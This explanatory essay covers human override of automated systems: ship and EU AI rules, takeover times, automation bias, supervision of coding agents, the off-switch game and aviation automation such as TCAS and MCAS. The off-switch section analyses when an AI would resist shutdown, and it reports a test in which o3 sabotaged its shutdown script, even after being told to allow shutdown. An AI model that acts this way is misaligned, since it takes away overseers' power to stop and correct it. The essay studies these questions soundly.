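A human must be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control the ship's navigation. The means of doing so should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control", and should work immediately. Simplicity helps a master who has just woken up. Independence matters because one fault could disable both the navigation software and an override built into it.

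IMO defines an override as taking over control, which is more demanding than stopping. A cargo ship that shuts down its engine may drift into another ship's path. Designers therefore have to plan fallback states, safer conditions that the ship enters when it can't continue normally. If the ship loses its connection to shore, a remote master can't override it, and the ship may have to enter a fallback state by itself.

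The Code uses prior approval where there is time for it. The navigation system can't use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. If conditions during the voyage call for a deviation from the plan, the system should alert the master, but the Code doesn't say it must wait for an answer. Waiting could cause a collision that the deviation would have prevented.

Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, based on a draft of the Code, that human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The adopted wording mostly avoids this problem because it defines equipment as autonomous if the equipment can determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions, even if a person keeps the right to step in.

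A more serious difficulty is that the Code expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. People who have watched a reliable system for hours often aren't prepared. The Code also doesn't limit a master to one ship, though each ship can have only one master at a time. A remote centre may run several ships. It can sort their alarms by ship and pass some to another workstation, but this helps less when three ships have problems at once than when only one does.

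As of 5 December 2026, the IMO hasn't decided how to test any of this. IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) schedules the next session of its Maritime Safety Committee for 14 to 18 December. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says the committee will restart a working group to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which countries try out the Code. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise that framework at the session. The IMO plans to adopt a binding code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

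Leite Neves da Luz wants the trial phase to include attempted overrides under time pressure and a study of those that fail. This would be more informative than counting accident-free voyages, because a voyage on which nobody needed the override doesn't show whether it works. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article from the ship-certification company DNV, Kasimatis also lists human oversight and intervention among the open questions.

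### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent isn't classed as high-risk unless somebody uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity.

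The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides an AI system to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to use a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state.

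*EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, explains that Article 26(2) also places duties on the organisation that uses the system. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The guide adds that a company can build these controls and still fail, for example if an overseer needs a superior's permission before overriding anything, or if the stop button halts the software but leaves the equipment in a dangerous state.

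The two sets of rules cover the four conditions unequally:

| | Autonomous-ship code | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate, timely and unambiguous information about the ship and its systems | Understanding of the system's abilities, limits and output |
| Time | "Ample time" to understand the situation and take control | No explicit requirement |
| Authority | One responsible human master, with overriding authority | Overseers with the authority they need |
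| Means | An override that is simple, independent and immediate | A way to override output, and a stop that leaves the system in a safe state |

The AI Act doesn't address time, which matters less for a hiring system, where an employer can usually wait a day before rejecting someone, than for AI that controls machinery. But the Act identifies over-reliance as a danger, while the ship code only recommends designing watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive.

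Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

### The time test

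A human can override an AI in time only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose two ships are 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles per hour. They will meet in 3/30 of an hour, which is 6 minutes. The master's deadline comes earlier, because a large ship turns slowly. If it needs 2 minutes to turn clear, the master has 4 minutes, or 240 seconds. Here are possible times for a remote master who is watching this ship and for one who is dealing with another:

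| | Watching this ship (seconds) | Busy with another ship (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 10 | 90 |
| Understand the situation | 60 | 120 |
| Decide what to do | 20 | 20 |
| Take control and order the turn | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 250 |

The busy master is 10 seconds too late, despite having the authority and a working override. An alarm at 4 nautical miles would add 2 minutes, enough for either master. But it would also go off for more ships that were never going to collide, and the master might start to ignore it.

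An AI agent can permanently delete a folder in a second, before anyone watching notices, so a faster stop button or a more attentive user wouldn't help. The human has to approve irreversible deletions in advance. The agent waits for that approval, so the human can take as long as necessary to understand the request.

A stop button is more useful when damage builds up gradually. If an agent deletes 1,000 files at one per second and the user stops it after 15 seconds, 985 files survive. Designers can also give users more time to notice a mistake, for example by keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days. When a human has no time to react or to approve an action beforehand, as with two aircraft seconds from a collision, designers have to rely on an automatic system to avoid the collision.

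### How long people take to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take control. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

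In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A design that allowed only 2.7 seconds would leave many drivers too little time. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. Some of the slow drivers would have hurried in an emergency, but a safe design has to allow for the slowest people.

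Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds and found that drivers given the shorter warning reacted sooner but made worse decisions. A driver under time pressure can therefore react quickly without having had enough time to understand the road.

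A person supervising an AI agent may need much longer to take over than a driver in an automated car. The driver can see the road and already knows how to drive. A programmer whose agent has just changed 40 files may be able to stop it in a second, but has to work out what each change does before continuing the work, which could take all afternoon.

### Why people trust reliable systems too much

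In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simple flight simulator and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Volunteers caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They seem to have stopped checking a system that behaved consistently. Part of the problem was that steering and managing fuel also required their attention.

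Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a similar result in 1999. Students doing a simulated flight task without automated help missed about 3% of the events they had to respond to. Students with a usually reliable aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed the correct information.

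*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, concludes that an AI becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable, because people come to trust accurate systems. It says that Article 14 neither acknowledges this problem nor seriously addresses it. The criticism that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge the problem is unfair to the final text, which mentions automation bias. But the criticism that it doesn't seriously address the problem is stronger, because knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it.

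An AI that is harder to supervise can still lead to less harm. Suppose one AI makes mistakes in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 2% of tasks go wrong. A better AI makes mistakes in 1% of tasks, but its supervisor has become complacent and catches only 30% of them. Now 0.7% of tasks go wrong, even though the human contributes less. This advantage can disappear if the remaining mistakes are much more serious. If each one does ten times as much damage, the better AI causes more than three times as much harm in total.

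The 1993 experiment suggests that a company might keep supervisors alert by occasionally planting a harmless failure, as airlines do in simulators. The company could also measure how many of these failures the supervisors catch.

### How people supervise coding agents

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, according to an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

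New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 or more sessions, this rose to over 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. These figures come from jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study.

These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that they supervise better. Users who turn on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad step that they could otherwise have refused when the agent asked, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which republishes the study, cautions that some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had, since Claude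 Code required manual approval by default.

How long the agent works at a stretch also affects whether anyone can interrupt it. The median turn, meaning the agent's work between two user messages, lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who stepped away for a few minutes would usually return to finished work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A user has plenty of time to interrupt a turn that long but may no longer know what the agent is doing.

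Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve every action keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, and cites this as a sign that review can become habitual.

Good and bad supervision can both produce that figure. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 20 that are safe but unhelpful. A careless user who refused 30 requests at random would have about a one-in-four chance of catching even one dangerous request. Both users would approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, someone would have to plant dangerous requests and see how many each user refused.

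In auto mode, a separate AI model screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. Anthropic found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and has made it the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic compared auto mode with the way people review in practice, so the results don't show that it would beat someone who read every request carefully. Business users who adopted auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, though the busiest programmers may have been the most eager to adopt it.

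Auto mode reduces the number of decisions a human has to make, but a user who relies on interrupting can't stop a deletion that takes a second, so the screening model has to catch it. A company can still require a human's approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, since people are more likely to read requests that come once a day than once a minute.

### How override differs between the arrangements

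The way a team shares authority affects which of the four conditions is hardest to meet:

| | What an override involves | What the human is most likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | Vetoing or changing any decision | Time and attention for every decision |
| Delegated domains | Taking back the domain | Up-to-date information about the domain |
| Equal initiative | Undoing the AI's action, which the AI may then redo | Authority to make the decision final |

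In a strict hierarchy, the human can veto any of the AI's actions without first taking back the task, but reviewing those actions takes a lot of attention. A human who needs 20 seconds to judge each action can judge 180 an hour. An AI that takes one action per second takes 3,600 an hour, so the human can judge at most 5% of them. The human has to choose which actions to review, or let software choose.

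With delegated domains, the patron may take the sauce back after an hour in the garden and have no idea what is in the pan. The human at the top of aviation's Level 2B can override an AI that controls the aircraft's speed, but has the same problem if they haven't been watching the speed.

Separating the right to stop from the right to take over helps because stopping can require less knowledge. The patron can turn off the burner without knowing how far the sauce has reduced, then find out before deciding what to do next. The delegation agreement could let the patron stop the robot at any moment but require a report from the robot before the patron takes over the cooking. This works only when stopping is safe. An AI that is flying an aircraft can't pause while the pilot catches up, so the pilot needs to follow the flight closely enough to take over at once.

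Under equal initiative, neither the patron nor the robot has final say over the heat. The team can fix this by letting the patron stop any task and barring the robot from restarting it without the patron's consent. Without the restart rule, the patron would have to stay by the stove to keep the robot from starting again. These rules add a little hierarchy, but the robot can still start other tasks without being asked.

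The patron's right to stop a task also has to cover tasks the patron didn't know about. If the robot starts washing pans, tidying the fridge and answering the door, nobody may notice which task is going wrong. A list of the tasks under way, with a stop button beside each, would let the patron stop any of them without following the robot around.

### The off-switch game

An AI might resist an override if it expects to do better by carrying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, uses a mathematical model of one AI and one human to examine when the AI would have a reason not to resist. The AI can act, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off.

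Suppose the AI is considering an act that has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Only the human knows which it is. Switching the AI off is worth 0.

| | If the act is good (80%) | If the act is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI defers to a faultless human | 10 | 0 | 8 |

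Deferring is worth twice as much as acting because the human lets the good act go ahead and blocks the bad one. In general, if U is the act's uncertain value to the human, deferring to a faultless human is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of acting and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the AI thinks the act could turn out good or bad. Such an AI has no reason to disable its off switch, because the switch helps it achieve its goal.

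Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 when e is below 1/3, so the AI should defer to a human who errs less than a third of the time. If waiting for the human loses 1 point, the limit falls to 1/4.

The result changes if the human approves almost everything. If they approve 97% of both good and bad acts, deferring is worth only 3.88, slightly less than acting without asking. An AI gains from deferring only if the human can tell good acts from bad ones, so it has no reason to defer to a supervisor who approves requests out of fatigue.

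An AI also gains less from deferring as it becomes more certain. If it thinks the act is 99% likely to be good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a faultless human is worth 9.9, so it should defer only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. This is reasonable if the AI is right. But if the true probability is still 80% and the human errs 5% of the time, the overconfident AI will act, which is worth 4, when deferring would have been worth 7.4. Ryan Carey made the related point in 2018 that an AI can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its designers made a mistake in what they taught it about human values.

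The model's stronger assumption is that the AI wants whatever the human wants and is uncertain only about what that is. If the AI instead valued finishing its task at 10, whether or not the act was good for the human, acting would be worth 10 to it and deferring to the faultless human only 8, because the human would block the act one time in five. Uncertainty about human values wouldn't make this AI defer, because it doesn't care about those values.

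The human in the original game also knows whether the act is good. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues found that when the AI and the human see different things, even an AI with the same goals as a perfectly rational human may sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown. For example, the robot may have seen a pan smouldering under its lid, while the patron sees only a robot rushing about with a wet towel and tells it to stop. The robot could often solve this by telling the patron about the pan, but it may not have time.

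The game therefore shows one set of conditions under which an AI would have reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show that today's models meet them. In a 2025 test by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3, since replaced by newer models, was solving maths problems when it was told that the computer would soon shut down. It sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The model could edit the script because it was stored on the computer the model was using, whereas a switch out of the model's reach would have worked every time.

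## When a machine may overrule the human

In a few narrow domains, people have deliberately let a machine overrule a human, whereas an AI that sabotages its own shutdown takes authority that nobody gave it. In these domains, danger can arrive too fast for any human to respond in time, or the person may be unconscious or too disoriented to tell which way is up.

A fighter pilot can be incapacitated and have too little time to recover. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses about 600 feet per second, so from 10,000 feet it hits the ground in about 17 seconds. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn typically needs around 25 seconds to regain useful control.

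The main systems described here follow fixed rules that engineers set in advance and are not learned AI. They still provide the best operating record available, because airlines and air forces have used them for years and investigators have reconstructed their worst failures second by second. No learned system with the power to overrule a pilot has a comparable record.

### Collision avoidance in the air

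Most airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort:

1. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft up to once a second. Their transponders (radios that reply automatically) give their altitude, and the delay in the reply gives their distance.
2. If the projected flight paths come too close, a voice announces "traffic, traffic", usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The crew look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
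3. If the danger persists, TCAS compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance, then issues the mildest instruction that gives enough. This usually happens 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.
4. If both aircraft have TCAS, one unit chooses first and sends the other a message ruling out the same direction.
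5. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and follows the instruction. Once TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew return to the path the controller had cleared.

An instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, is officially called a "resolution advisory", but crews have to follow it. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a controller who learns of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path. TCAS therefore overrules the controller, though the pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly it.

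### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
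| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend", and the pilot soon does |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller had also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

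The Tupolev crew had a reason to obey the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alarm and the main phone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

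TCAS had chosen compatible manoeuvres, but they would work only if both crews followed them. One crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

Three months later, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advisories even when a controller instructs otherwise. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, adopted a rule to this effect, with an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take priority over TCAS. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also tells pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The pilot in command is still responsible, and under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* must take whatever action will best avert a collision.

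Pilots haven't reliably followed advisories, despite a clear rule. Using radar recordings from European airspace, EUROCONTROL found that pilots were correctly following only 55% of initial advisories after eight seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Some pilots misread the display, gave priority to the controller or trusted their own view of the traffic.

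Even so, TCAS seems to prevent most of the collisions it is meant to prevent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which it cut the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. Both figures depend on the simulated encounters and on how well the simulated pilots behave.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

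The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than TCAS by taking control of the aircraft. It runs on many US F-16 fighters and, since 2019, on the F-35. A computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted escape path with a stored map of the terrain. When the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control once the path is clear. The pilot can override it with a switch.

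Auto GCAS is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably turn off a system that kept interfering. According to a page from the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, it is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of one such recovery, considered the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's official count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one more of each in *Auto GCAS*. Neither page dates its count, so the higher count may just include a more recent save.

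These saves are unusually good evidence because flight data can show that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. AFRL also estimates that 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both estimates are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, though that is a projection, unlike the count of 12 pilots saved.

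A single pull-up is not enough help for a pilot who stays unconscious. Autoland, a system for small civil aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there and land. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency. The system activated itself on a twin-engine Beechcraft after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure, and landed the aircraft in Colorado.

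### Limits on what an Airbus pilot can command

In 1988, Airbus introduced flight envelope protection on the A320, designed to keep the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and forces at which it can fly safely. The pilot moves a sidestick, and computers set how far the control surfaces move. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal force of gravity). They also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing stalls (loses lift) if this angle gets too large.

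A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can therefore pull the stick all the way back without stalling. The limits stay in force however long the pilot pushes against them, and no ordinary cockpit control turns them off. If the computers detect that they no longer have reliable data, they drop some of the protections and give the pilot more direct control.

Boeing gave its 777 softer limits, which a pilot can exceed by pulling harder. Supporters of soft limits point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. Supporters of hard limits reply that envelope protection might have prevented the fall. Both could be right, since a limit that prevents most emergencies can still hinder recovery from a rare one.

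Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position soon after it left Bilbao. The computers were designed to reject one reading that disagreed with the other two, so they rejected the correct one. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew levelled off by holding the stick back, and later removed the protection by switching off a unit that supplied air data.

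### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. They tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. In its original form it worked like this:

1. MCAS activated if the angle of attack seemed too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors.
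2. It moved part of the tail for up to about ten seconds, pushing the nose down.
3. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high.
4. To stop it completely, the pilots had to turn off the tail's electric motor with two other switches and then adjust the tail with a hand wheel.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, turned off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely.

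Boeing then published instructions for turning the motor off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so after another sensor failed, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel. The motor later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and turns itself off if they disagree. It acts once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

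### Five features of the four systems

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Airbus protection | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Collision predicted within seconds | Last moment to avoid the ground | Aircraft reaches a set limit | High angle of attack, in hand flying with flaps up |
| Reliable sensing | Good, but can't detect aircraft without a working transponder | Good, if the position and map are correct | Three sensors compared | One sensor |
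| Short action | About 25 seconds on average | A few seconds | As long as the aircraft is at the limit | About ten seconds, repeated without end |
| Notice to the crew | Voice and display | Symbols on the display | Training and marks on the display | None |
| Way to cancel | Pilot can decline if it's unsafe | Override switch | Only by switching off equipment | Two switches, then a hand wheel |

MCAS was designed to trigger only in narrow conditions, but one bad sensor could set it off in ordinary flight. Its sensing was unreliable, its action wasn't brief, and it gave the crew no notice. The crew could cancel it, but the Lion Air captain didn't know what he was cancelling, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew couldn't fly the aircraft well enough after cancelling it. A cancel switch is therefore of little use unless the human can recognise the problem and manage without the machine.

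At Überlingen, TCAS had all five features and the aircraft still collided. The crews knew about the TCAS advisories, but the controller didn't, because no system sent them to his screen. The Tupolev crew also lacked a clear rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller. A machine that can overrule one person therefore has to be coordinated with everyone else who is giving orders. BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically, and some countries now do.

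The features can also conflict. An easy way to cancel protects a pilot from a faulty machine, but a disoriented pilot might use it to cancel the manoeuvre that would have saved them. Suppose the patron has authorised the household robot to shut off the gas if it detects a leak, but not to decide how hot the sauce should be. The robot should act only when two detectors agree, close the valve once, announce what it has done and let the patron reopen it. But if fumes have already confused the patron, the robot should perhaps keep the valve closed until the air clears.

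### Extending the authority to learned systems

Supporters of giving learned systems this kind of authority can point to the pilots saved by Auto GCAS and to the 45% of TCAS advisories that pilots don't follow correctly. They can also argue that hand-written rules are hard to improve. Katz and colleagues write that small changes to TCAS can affect its collision risk and alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict, so each change needs extensive analysis.

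ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, relies less on hand-written rules. Its designers specified how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and how bad a collision or an unnecessary alert would be. A computer then worked backwards from possible collisions to calculate the best response in each situation, and stored the results in a table where ACAS X looks them up during flight. EUROCONTROL reports a validation study in which the version for large aircraft issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS and was safer overall, though TCAS did better in some kinds of encounter. European regulators approved it in March 2025.

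ACAS X shows that people can trust a machine even though no engineer wrote its individual responses. But its table is fixed, and its designers can test it against millions of simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, could avoid dividing the situation into table entries. They warn that these methods are "often brittle" and need careful tuning to be safe.

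Opponents worry most about situations that weren't in the training data. A learned system may respond well to thousands of familiar emergencies and badly to one that looks only slightly different. If every aircraft in a fleet uses the same network, they all have the same weakness, whereas human pilots who make mistakes in strange situations don't all make the same one.

A system that is rarely needed can also do harm on ordinary flights, so counting the crashes it prevents isn't enough to judge whether it makes flying safer. Suppose it prevents nine crashes in every million flights but intervenes unnecessarily on 100 others. If one in 50 of those unnecessary interventions causes a crash, the system prevents nine crashes and causes two. If one in ten does, it causes ten, and passengers would be safer without it.

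It is hard to prove that the harm is rare enough. Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures of a system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company would need about three billion hours without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. The world's passenger and cargo jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so the test would take them 40 years.

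Engineers don't test ordinary flight software for that long either. Instead, they write down what it must do and trace each part of the code to those requirements. EASA points out that this is harder for a learned system, because its behaviour depends on its training data and may be difficult to describe fully in requirements.

Mathematical proof can help check small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz (not the Katz cited above) and colleagues checked neural networks built to replace the tables in a version of ACAS X for drones. They proved that the networks always had certain safety properties, and found a case where one network violated another property. Each network had only 300 neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to check.

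The case for letting a machine overrule the human is strongest when the human cannot act. If a pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving, even a mediocre system is better than none. It is harder to make sure that the system acts only then. Designers could let a simple fixed-rule system decide when the emergency has begun, and give a learned system control only until it ends. They could also let a learned system handle normal flight and have a fixed-rule system such as Auto GCAS overrule it when necessary.

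### What aviation regulators allow

In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipated limits on approving machine learning for the two most critical classes of aircraft software, whose failure could destroy an aircraft or seriously endanger the people on board. A system that takes the controls near the ground could easily fall into one of these classes. EASA left room to revisit the limits as experience grows.

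EASA's June 2026 draft also explores reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", its Level 3, in which the human may be far away or absent. The draft is a step towards future rules and doesn't approve any particular system. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that companies should provide more evidence when more depends on the system.

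The US regulator, the FAA, also favours small steps. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it plans to start with lower-risk uses and apply the experience to more critical ones. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. A system that keeps learning would be harder to approve for emergencies, because it might have changed since the regulator tested it by the time it takes the controls.
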